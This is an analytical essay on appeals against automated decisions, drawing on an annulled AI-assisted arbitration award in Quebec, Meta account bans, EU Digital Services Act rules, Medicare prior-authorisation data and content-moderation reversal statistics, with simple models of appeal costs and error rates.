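The parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so they can correct a misread invoice but not a bad inference from it, and they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed. Gorer worries that arbitrators may become reviewers of a machine's output, and points to research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's conclusion even when it is wrong. The design offers some protection because the arbitrator can correct the analysis before the award is finished. It would offer more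 if the arbitrator wrote down a provisional view of the case before reading the analysis.

The association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% sooner. Its page describes the figures as early results, while Gorer calls the savings early estimates and Akin attributes them to trials. Akin also reports the association's projection that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would be a cut of 40–50%, whereas the advertised 20–25% would shorten cases only to about 45 to 60 days. All of these figures are given without a number of completed cases, so they are safer to treat as the association's own estimates. They also don't measure whether the awards are right.

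Before filing a case, lawyers can test it on the association's Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI Arbitrator to model how an arbitrator might analyse the claims. This could persuade people with weak claims to settle, but it may also let a party rehearse its arguments on much the same system that will draft the award.

### The Quebec award

On 22 April 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec set aside an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. Osman, a company that houses adults in care, had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority. Its contract required notice of any dispute within 90 days, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the notice came almost three years late.

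The arbitrator's analysis cited six authorities. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, five of them did not exist (three court cases, an arbitral award and an academic article), and the sixth was a real decision that did not support his point. The court inferred that he had handed the reasoning to an AI tool and had "abdicated his role in reviewing the outcome" (quoted in Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, 2026).

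The court had three objections to this. The parties had chosen this arbitrator and were entitled to his decision. They were also entitled to his reasons, because having to write reasons makes a decision-maker consider the issues. And arbitrators must deliberate in private so that the award reflects their own opinion. Researchers and translators may help, but no person or program may take over the reasoning.

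The court agreed with the arbitrator that the 90-day clause was valid, but still told the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, as Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* records. It thought the invented cases were central to the arbitrator's reasoning and likely to damage the parties' confidence in the outcome. It added that AI drafting or a false citation would not always void an award, and that a court may let the award stand if the fault could not reasonably have affected the outcome.

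Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect overreliance on AI without obvious mistakes such as false citations. An arbitrator who signs an accurate draft without reading it has delegated just as much as one who signs a flawed draft. As models get better at citing real cases, courts will have fewer false citations to use as evidence. Operators could provide better evidence by logging what the reviewer opened, how long they spent on it and what they changed.

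The American Arbitration Association's process addresses part of the Quebec court's criticism, because both parties agree in advance that AI will draft the award and that a named arbitrator will decide the case. Akin still warns that a losing party could resist enforcement abroad. The New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing awards across borders, covers awards "made by arbitrators", and the loser could argue that a machine made the award.

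Quebec's courts have a stricter rule. Under their guidelines, which the lawyer Kyla Lee describes in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026), judges may use generative AI to revise or translate text they have already written, but not to assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft reasons. A Quebec judge therefore could not work the way the association's arbitrators do.

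### Banned accounts at Meta

In March 2026 Meta promised that people would "continue to play a key role" in its most critical decisions, and gave appeals against disabled accounts as an example. The promise doesn't commit Meta to having a person read each appeal, and many users say that nobody read theirs.

Camille Hanson and her husband teach English from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. Constantin's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports that Hanson appealed, and that a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. Notebookcheck's *Instagram* adds that Meta never said which post was the problem. CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026) reports that a Toronto woman whose accounts Meta had permanently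 shut down said in September she could reach only AI chatbots. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals.

The Oversight Board took up the subject in June in its first case about a whole account, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). It upheld the ban because the account's owner had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board also received more than 750 public comments, many from people who said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments or that they did not understand why it had banned them. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the comments don't show how common these problems are.

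The Board said that an appeal is not effective if it runs "the same decision through the same automated process" with the same inputs. It wants users to be able to give written reasons, and platforms to prioritise human review in "edge cases", above all where somebody can lose an account over a single violation. This is close to the routing rule above, provided that a split panel is a good sign of an edge case. Hacked accounts are harder to handle, because the models may all correctly classify the posts as violations even though the owner didn't write them. The form should therefore list "somebody else was using my account" as a separate ground, and a reviewer should check the login records.

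The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. It still has no power to hear users' complaints about banned accounts. Meta said it would respond in two months, according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026).

Meta responded separately to the *New York Times*, which had reported Hanson's case and others. Besides claiming fewer mistakes, a spokesman said that the new tools catch 10% more violations than human staff. He also said that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, the new tools did not cause these bans, but a working appeal should correct a wrongful ban whichever tool imposed it. Neither of Meta's percentages measures how well its appeals do that.

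### Where the law requires a person

Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide complaints about moderation under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The rule covers removed posts and banned accounts but exempts small platforms. It doesn't specify how much the staff must do. The phrase "not solely" describes the decisions themselves, which suggests that a person has to take part in each one, though a platform might argue that supervising the system and checking samples is enough. If a person does have to take part, a unanimous panel could not reject a complaint by itself. If Meta's software alone rejected Hanson's appeal from Portugal, Meta probably broke this rule, and she could also have gone to an outside dispute body.

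Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies more widely but has more exceptions. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents or another law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Under European regulators' guidance, a token gesture does not count, and the person who steps in must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

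Several US states restrict how health insurers can refuse care. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny, delay or modify care because it is not medically necessary. Arizona and Texas have passed similar limits. These laws leave insurers free to automate approvals, so an insurer could pay at once when a panel unanimously favours the patient and send every other appeal to a clinician. State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves. Federal rules require those plans to give an appeal to someone who neither made the initial decision nor works under the person who did. That reviewer must consult a health professional if the refusal rested on medical judgement.

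### Whether people are owed a human decision

One argument for having a person decide the appeal is that rules never foresee everything. The Quebec court noted that the law often asks decision-makers to use discretion and consider community values and the circumstances of the people involved, which in its view AI generally cannot do. People, unlike models, can also be held responsible. A reviewer who upholds a ban on a family's business can be made to explain the decision and can lose their job over it. A person also probably makes different mistakes from a panel of models, and so may notice what all of them missed.

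One argument against having humans decide appeals is that, when human review is scarce, it tends to go to people with connections, while a machine can read every appeal in full. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, lost her accounts over alleged child abuse material after hackers had seized them. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the *New York Times* intervened, Constantin reports. The journalist in the Oversight Board's case had to complain to people she knew at Meta before it reviewed the threats against her.

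The number of appeals makes this hard to avoid. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts its mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in a quarter, which could still mean 100 million mistakes or more. If people appealed 50 million removals in a quarter, both correct and mistaken, and each appeal took five minutes to review, Meta would need about 8,300 full-time reviewers. It would need about 1,200 to 2,200 if people reviewed only the 14–27% of cases that split the panel in the earlier table. Few companies could hire good reviewers in every language their systems cover. Meta says its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered around 80 languages.

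Much of the disagreement comes from people imagining different human reviewers. Supporters of a right to a human decision usually imagine someone with time to read the file and the power to reverse the decision, while critics imagine someone with a backlog and a target to meet. Patients suing the insurer Cigna allege that its doctors signed refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes the allegations. If they are true, the patients got human decisions but would have been better off with a model that read their records.

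For a removed holiday photo, a consistent machine review, with a person deciding split cases, is probably fairer than a human review that most people can't get. The argument for a human reviewer is much stronger when the decision ends someone's livelihood or denies them treatment, because these cases are fewer and a mistake does more harm. That reviewer should have the original file, enough time to read it and no penalty for disagreeing with the machine.

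## Who appeals, at what cost and how often

A reviewer can correct only the decisions that somebody appeals. Shavell (1995) argues in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that the losing side often knows things about a mistake that the court does not. If the people who were wronged appeal and the others don't, the higher court reconsiders only a small group of cases in which mistakes are likely. This can be cheaper than improving every first hearing.

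Whether people sort themselves in this way depends on what an appeal costs them. Let $B$ be the value of winning, $q_e$ the chance of winning after an error, and $q_c$ the chance of winning after a correct decision. Somebody who thinks only about money appeals when the expected gain is larger than the cost $c$, which includes time as well as fees. Only the wronged appeal if

$$q_c B < c < q_e B.$$

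If winning is worth $1,000, $q_e$ is 0.8 and $q_c$ is 0.2, the cost must be between $200 and $800. If the reviewer starts to give in to pressure and $q_c$ rises to 0.5, the range narrows to $500 to $800. A cost of $400 would then no longer keep unjustified appeals out.

The table applies these numbers to 1,000 people, 100 of whom received a wrong decision.

| Cost of appealing | Chance of overturning a right decision | Who appeals | Fixed | Spoiled | Errors afterwards |
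|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | 20% | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| $400 | 20% | The 100 wronged | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| $400 | 50% | Everyone | 80 | 450 | 470 |
| $10 | 20% | Everyone | 80 | 180 | 200 |
| $10 | 2% | Everyone | 80 | 18 | 38 |

If AI tools cut the cost of appealing to $10, everyone appeals, and the process leaves twice as many errors as having no appeals. The reviewer in the fourth row is no worse than the one in the second, but it makes more mistakes because the cost no longer deters unjustified appeals. A $10 cost would deter them only if $q_c$ were below 1%. The last row shows that an operator can do without deterrence if the reviewer is accurate enough, although it then has to handle ten times as many appeals.

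If only wronged people appeal, as in Shavell's model, the reviewer can infer from the appeal alone that the initial decision was wrong, and reverse it without reading anything. But then every appeal succeeds, so everyone has a reason to appeal. Schwartz's *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* questions Shavell's result that people bring only legitimate appeals. Shavell's model avoids the problem by assuming that appeal judges look only at what happened at the trial. An operator can do something similar by requiring a reason from the file for every reversal, however often appellants turn out to be right.

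### When people misjudge their chances or can't afford the cost

In the model, people know whether they were wronged, but someone who receives a vague notice may not. A wronged user who thinks the chance of winning is 10% when it is 80% will value an appeal at only $100 and won't pay $400 to make one. A counterfeiter who wrongly expects to win 60% of the time will pay the $400.

The same cost does not deter everyone equally. A company may barely notice $400 in fees and lost working time, while a pensioner may have to borrow the money. Someone recovering from a stroke may be unable to spend an afternoon on the phone. Healthy and well-off people are therefore more likely to appeal, whether or not they are right.

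The effect of a flat cost also depends on the stakes. A cost of $100 deters even wronged people when winning is worth $100, because their expected gain is only $80, but it deters nobody when winning is worth $1,000. An operator that charges a fee should therefore set it by type of case, and charge much less to contest a deleted photo than a banned business account.

### Refused care in Medicare Advantage

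American health insurance provides some of the best data on who appeals. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Its insurers require approval in advance, called prior authorisation, for many kinds of care. They increasingly use AI to review requests, but the published figures don't separate AI decisions from human ones.

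In 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, or about 470,000. The insurers reversed 80.7% of those, or about 380,000, at least partly.

The 80% figure covers only refusals that were appealed, and nobody reviewed the other 88.5%. Even if every appeal reached the right result, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed refusals were right, to 98%, if all of them were wrong. Shavell's sorting would put the true figure near the bottom of that range. If illness, paperwork and ignorance decide who appeals, the unappealed refusals may be wrong nearly as often as the appealed ones. We would have to review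 unappealed refusals to find out which is closer to the truth.

House Democrats blurred this distinction in a June 2026 letter, writing that appeals overturned 95% of refused requests for post-acute care, the care people receive after a hospital stay (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). The 95% applies only to refusals that people appealed, and only to one of the three types of post-acute care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the federal inspector general's figures for all three types. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

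| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The cost of filing does not easily explain why so few refusals of skilled nursing are appealed. Traditional Medicare, the version run by the government, paid an average of $16,000 for a skilled nursing stay in 2023. With a 95% chance of winning, an appeal would be worth about $15,000, yet 82% of refusals went unappealed. Perhaps those patients had weaker cases or had somewhere else to go. Time may have mattered more than money, because a refusal delayed care by five or six days on average, and a patient waiting in a hospital bed may accept whatever care is available.

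A successful appeal doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake either. The first request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. Medicare Advantage insurers also have a reason to give in. If they uphold their own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the plan's public quality rating. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2025. The figure was 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Neither of these two has automatic outside review, and the inspector general has suggested that this explains part of the difference.

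A low appeal rate doesn't always come with a high reversal rate. In 2024, members of Kaiser's plans appealed against only 1.6% of refusals and won 51% of those appeals, the lowest success rate among the large insurers. In traditional Medicare, people appealed against 6.4% of refusals in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals. These figures are evidence against the idea that insurers refuse everything and give in to anyone who complains, but they don't show that the unappealed refusals were sound.

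### How much the threat of an appeal deters

Appeals may also improve decisions that nobody appeals. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) argues that the threat of reversal discourages first deciders from straying too far from what society wants. If they anticipate appeals correctly, they decide well and few people appeal, so the benefit takes few resources.

The threat of appeals is weak when few people appeal. At the 2024 rates, an insurer that wrongly refused 100 requests for care worth $10,000 each would have to pay for about nine of them. It would keep about $907,000 of the $1 million, before the cost of handling appeals. Wronged patients may appeal more often than average, which would reduce the saving. Still, if a reversal only makes the insurer pay what it already owed, profitable wrongful refusals remain profitable unless nearly everyone appeals.

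Lawsuits can strengthen the threat. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others. The company that runs the tool says it only supports care and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary.

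The 90% error rate that social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, as Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 patients, 20 would have appealed and 18 would have won, which leaves the error rate for the other 9,980 almost entirely unknown. The 0.2% is far below the 18% that the inspector general found for skilled nursing, so the two figures probably measure different things.

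No court has yet decided how often the algorithm was wrong, or whether it replaced physicians' judgement. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on the tool, some dating back to 2017, along with pay and performance records for the staff involved.

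The plaintiffs also want to recover part of their premiums, arguing that they paid for a review by clinicians and didn't get one. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) calls this the "price premium". If this claim succeeds, it could compensate people who never appealed, because it doesn't require proof that each refusal was wrong. UnitedHealth wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the company amend its answer and asked both sides to propose later deadlines. Under the court's earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had to ask for class-action status by the end of December 2026, and the case was expected to be ready for trial in December 2027.

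### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026 the federal government expanded prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required it. The pilot, called WISeR, covers services such as steroid injections for back pain in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies, which are encouraged to use AI, review the requests and receive a share of the savings from care that Medicare doesn't pay for. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that a human clinician must review every refusal.

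CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, pays a company nothing for a refusal that is overturned on resubmission or appeal. This gives companies some reason to be careful. But in traditional Medicare in 2022, appeals reversed only 1,323 of 72,029 refusals, or 1.8%. At that rate, appeals would cost a company less than 2% of its refusal payments, though resubmissions would add to the loss. Low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, according to records obtained by EFF, a digital-rights group. The same records show that two of the six companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

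Some people had little chance to appeal. In February CMS told Zyter, the company handling Arizona, it had learned that no decision letters had gone out to patients or providers. Zyter replied that the problems were technical and that it was meeting deadlines by the end of the month. CMS also complained that Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters. A low appeal rate from those months would partly reflect missing letters.

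In Texas, physician review corrected errors without anyone having to complain. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a report that about 62% of requests there were approved initially, rising to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. The physicians approved more than half of the requests that had failed at first. Appeals would have caught those mistakes only if patients or their doctors had contested each refusal.

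Refusals also affect what doctors ask for. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the pilot states received steroid injections 15% less often than trends elsewhere would predict, and the other targeted services nearly 20% less often. The gap was largest in the first three months. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Part of the drop may come from doctors who decided asking wasn't worth the trouble. Their patients were never refused, so they don't appear in appeal statistics.

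The pilot is still running, and CMS plans to continue it until the end of 2031. In July, Senate Republicans voted down an attempt to end it, on party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A House committee had voted to cut off its funding a month earlier, but that bill stalled. Opponents will have another chance when the current spending law expires on 11 December 2026.

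### Refundable fees

An operator can weaken the conflict between deterring bad appeals and discouraging good ones by refunding the fee to appellants who win. If the fee $F$ is the only cost, somebody with a chance $q$ of winning should appeal when

$$qB > (1-q)F, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad F < \frac{q}{1-q}\,B.$$

With the original numbers, a refundable fee between $250 and $4,000 attracts only wronged people, compared with $200 to $800 for a fee without a refund. A refundable fee of $300 costs wronged appellants $60 on average and other appellants $240. If pressure raises $q_c$ to 0.5, the minimum rises to $1,000, still well below the $4,000 maximum. But people have to pay upfront, so anyone with no savings needs a waiver.

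A computer now scores many of the written answers on STAAR, the Texas school tests. The state charges a fee for rescoring and refunds it if the score rises. With a fee of $50, a parent who sees a 10% chance of a higher score would expect to pay $45 on average, so asking for a rescore makes sense only if the higher score is worth more than $450. That is plausible for a student just below a passing mark, but not for most others.

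School districts can also request rescoring, and a district with a budget and good data can pick out the most suspicious scores, such as a zero for a long essay by a strong pupil. If many of those scores rise, the district has chosen well, but the state learns little about how often the computer is wrong. A rise also doesn't always mean the computer made a mistake, since a second marker can reasonably differ from the first. To measure the computer's accuracy, the state would have to rescore a random sample of all tests.

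### Appeals written by AI

The national insurance figures don't yet show the surge in appeals that we would expect from the $10 example. People appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2019, 11.7% in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, although chatbots that could draft a competent letter were widely available by then. Writing the letter may not have been the main obstacle. People also have to know about their right to appeal, obtain their medical records and often persuade a busy doctor to help.

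AI tools have improved a great deal since 2024, and agents can now collect documents and fill in forms as well as write. The figures that insurers had to publish for 2025 don't include the number of appeals. A surge in weak appeals would lower the success rate, so that rate could offer indirect evidence of one. It fell from 81% in 2024 to 67% in 2025, but the 2025 figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and this change in coverage may explain the whole drop. If people had appealed against every refusal in 2024, insurers would have received almost nine times as many appeals as they did.

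Cheaper appeals help people who were wronged but would otherwise give up. In the first row of the table above, a cost of $900 leaves all 100 mistakes in place. Cutting the cost to $10 reduces the mistakes to 38 if the reviewer rarely overturns a right decision, but increases them to 200 if it does so 20% of the time. An operator that expects more AI-written appeals should therefore improve its reviewer before considering a higher price.

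Asking for evidence can also deter weak appeals, and it is usually fairer than a fee because honest people can provide evidence more easily. Suppose $1,000 is at stake. A seller of genuine trainers would appeal if finding the manufacturer's invoice took $5 worth of time. A counterfeiter who had to spend $300 on a forgery with a 20% chance of working would not, because the expected return is only $200. Counterfeiters can use AI to forge invoices more cheaply, but they would still struggle to get the manufacturer to confirm them.

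AI could even bring Shavell's assumption closer to the truth. A tool that used the notice and the rules to give users an accurate estimate of their chances, whether 80% or 5%, would encourage people who were wronged to appeal and spare others the effort. A company that earns money from each appeal has less incentive to offer a tool that reports low chances accurately.

### Limits on persistence

A well-chosen cost stops deterring unjustified appeals if it covers repeated attempts. If a single hearing costs $400, an appellant with a 20% chance of overturning a right decision won't appeal. If the same $400 buys three independent hearings, the chance of at least one win rises to 49% and the expected gain to about $490, which makes the appeal worthwhile. Wronged people also benefit, since their chance of winning rises from 80% to 99%, but right decisions usually far outnumber wrong ones.

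A simple limit is one appeal for each ground in the notice. The shop whose post was removed for counterfeiting and for a banned link could contest both, preferably in one submission, but couldn't contest the counterfeiting finding again just because it disliked the answer. The operator has to define the grounds, or appellants will use chatbots to split one complaint into several.

After that, the operator should reopen a case only for new material that could change the result. Courts have similar rules, but an operator can apply this one more generously because checking takes little effort. The intake model that compares each claim with the file can also compare a new message with the earlier appeal. If the message contains only old claims, software can reply with a link to the decision and the reasons, without involving a reviewer. "New" should include an argument that nobody has addressed,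 even if it concerns an old document. Otherwise the owner of the breast cancer photographs could lose permanently because they didn't mention the exception for health information the first time.

Some people will keep filing hopeless appeals. Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. The suspension must follow a warning and last for a reasonable period. Losing often is not enough to justify it, because the platform has to assess each case individually and consider how many unfounded complaints the person made, what share of their complaints these were, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. The share matters because twelve hopeless complaints out of twelve look like abuse, while a newspaper that files 200 and gets twelve badly wrong is probably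 just careless.

Anger should not count towards a suspension. The policyholder with the burst pipe called her insurer thieves, but she was right about the payment. A suspension also blocks justified complaints, so first suspensions should be short. The platform should still accept reports of urgent problems, such as a hacked account, from suspended users.

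## What reversal rates in content moderation show

Content moderation generates far more appeals than health insurance does, and platforms in the European Union have to publish the outcomes. The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users two levels of appeal. Article 20 lets them complain to the platform, which must not rely on software alone to review its decision. Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator, whether or not they complained to the platform first. Both cover suspended accounts, removed posts, and reported posts that the platform left up.

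By September 2026, eleven of these outside bodies existed, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). All are free to users, and the platform pays the costs even when it wins. Their decisions don't bind the platform, which only has to engage with the process in good faith.

### Complaints to the platform

In about two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

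More detailed figures exist for the second half of 2025, the first period in which all platforms had to use the same reporting template. Platforms published a second round of reports in August 2026. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the 2025 reports of the very large platforms and finds that these platforms reversed their decisions, fully or in part, in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The reversal rate varied greatly between services.

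| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Meta's two main networks reversed 30.1% and 39.9% of the decisions users appealed. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes, so the overall reversal rate could be anywhere from 28% to 56%.

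Reversal rates probably differ partly because the businesses differ. A marketplace may take a listing down and restore it once the seller sends the right documents, so SHEIN's 93.5% could reflect routine document requests more than careless decisions. YouTube's low rate could mean that its reviewers are strict or that it receives many hopeless complaints. In the same six months, YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, more than 90% of all such suspensions by very large platforms.

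Reversal rates are not a reliable measure of errors. Judged by them, YouTube would be almost five times as accurate as TikTok, but TikTok is ahead on one of the platforms' own measures. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the figures that eight social networks gave for their automated systems. TikTok reported that 97.6% of the items its systems acted against had broken the rules, compared with 86.4% for users' content on YouTube. YouTube was ahead on overall accuracy, which also counts content that the systems correctly left alone, with 98.9% against 91.8%.

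These figures are hard to trust too. YouTube also reported that its systems catch only 0.15% of rule-breaking content, which is hard to believe. TikTok's reversals equalled about 2.8% of the 259 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative, close to the 2.4% error rate it reported for automated actions. This may be because TikTok counts a decision as an error only if somebody appealed and won. If so, its 97.6% accuracy figure would not account for mistakes that nobody appealed.

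Trujillo and colleagues found problems in all eight networks' data. YouTube, for example, reported that it had taken 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content, but the EU's public database of individual moderation decisions contained only about 170,000 of them.

### Disputes before outside bodies

Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit body in Dublin, hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and a few other services. It asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre can rule in the user's favour by default, although it may use the user's link to review content that is still online.

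Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 lists 2,907 decisions in which its staff saw the content. They overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of these cases (59%) and upheld it in 1,193. In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not provide the content and the user won by default. With these defaults included, users won 9,092 of 10,285 cases, or 88%.

The 88% figure mostly measures how often platforms failed to send the Centre the content. If the Centre had seen the content in every case, users might have won between 17% and 88% of the time. The results by type of dispute allow a better guess.

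| Dispute about | All decisions | Content seen | Overturned when content seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed content | Nearly 1,800 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | Over 3,200 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended account | About 5,200 | Under 150 | 35% |

Most of the cases behind the 59% concerned content left up, while most of the defaults concerned suspensions, where users won less often. Applying each rate to all the decisions in its row gives an overall rate of about 47%. This is a rough guess, because it relies on fewer than 150 suspensions, and those that platforms documented may not be typical.

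Like the missing invoice in the earlier example, a platform's failure to send the content can be evidence against its decision, but only if platforms are more likely to withhold content when their decision was wrong. Meta provided the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. If it sends almost nothing whether its decision was right or wrong, the missing content has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

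User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, has similar results. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, an article by Eder, Russo and colleagues written partly by its staff, reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025. The figure was 72.1% where it carried out a substantive legal review. In disputes over restricted content that it expected the platform to supply, User Rights had to decide 66% without full information, and it decided nearly all of those in the user's favor.

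User Rights also lets the platform reconsider its decision at the start of a case, and 35.8% of completed cases ended with the platform giving the user what they wanted. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. A platform that concedes early may have recognised a mistake, or may only have found restoring the post less trouble than defending its removal.

Platforms often don't carry out decisions that users win. They ended up treating the content as User Rights had recommended in 64.9% of its cases, including those where it had agreed with the platform. The rate was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and fewer than 7% against Meta. Appeals Centre Europe has no consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions. It sent platforms more than 1,000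 decisions in disputes from three campaign groups and knows of only a handful that were carried out. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, written by outside researchers and published in November 2026, lists the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions among five problem areas.

The Centre's reversal rate has also risen quickly. Users won about half of the cases with content in its first report, according to Courthouse News, and 59% in the second. In the year to September 2026 they won 74%, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

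The Centre began taking fraud cases only in December 2025, and these may have raised the rate. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of nearly 5,000 decisions with content were about scams left online, and that users won 86% of these. Without them the rate would still have been about 71%, so they explain only about a fifth of the rise. The rest could come from worse moderation, a different mix of other cases or a change in how the Centre reads the rules. Such a change is possible because its review team has more than doubled in recent months.

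### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People who believe they were wronged are more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them wrongly, an error rate of 5%. If 40% of the people it wronged complain and 4% of the others do, it receives 2,000 justified complaints and 3,800 unjustified ones. If it then accepts 70% of the justified complaints and 10% of the unjustified ones, it reverses 1,780 of the 5,800 decisions people complained about, or 31%. The same selection happens again at the second level of appeal.

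Suppose that 10% of the wronged people who lost their internal appeals go to an outside body, along with 1% of the others who lost. The body receives 60 justified disputes and 34 unjustified ones, so even if it decides every case correctly, it will overturn 64% of the decisions it reviews. The same moderation then has an error rate of 5%, an internal reversal rate of 31% and an outside reversal rate of 64%. These reversal rates are close to the 30% and 59% in the real data, but many other error rates could produce them.

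Selection is much stronger in practice than in this example. Maynard counts about one outside dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the outside disputes decided in the second half of 2025. The Commission's figure for the first half of the year is 52%, so the later figure probably includes many defaults.

A few organisations can also shape the results. Among disputes over content left up where Appeals Centre Europe saw the content, the three campaign groups brought about half and won 68% of theirs. Everybody else won about 58%. Groups that collect hate speech professionally presumably know the platforms' rules well and pick clear violations. Another non-profit submitted hundreds of disputes over racist Instagram comments about a Champions League football match, and the Centre decided for it in all 20 cases reviewed by the time of the report.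 These decisions are good evidence that Instagram had left racist abuse online, but we can infer little from them about how often Instagram misjudges reports in general.

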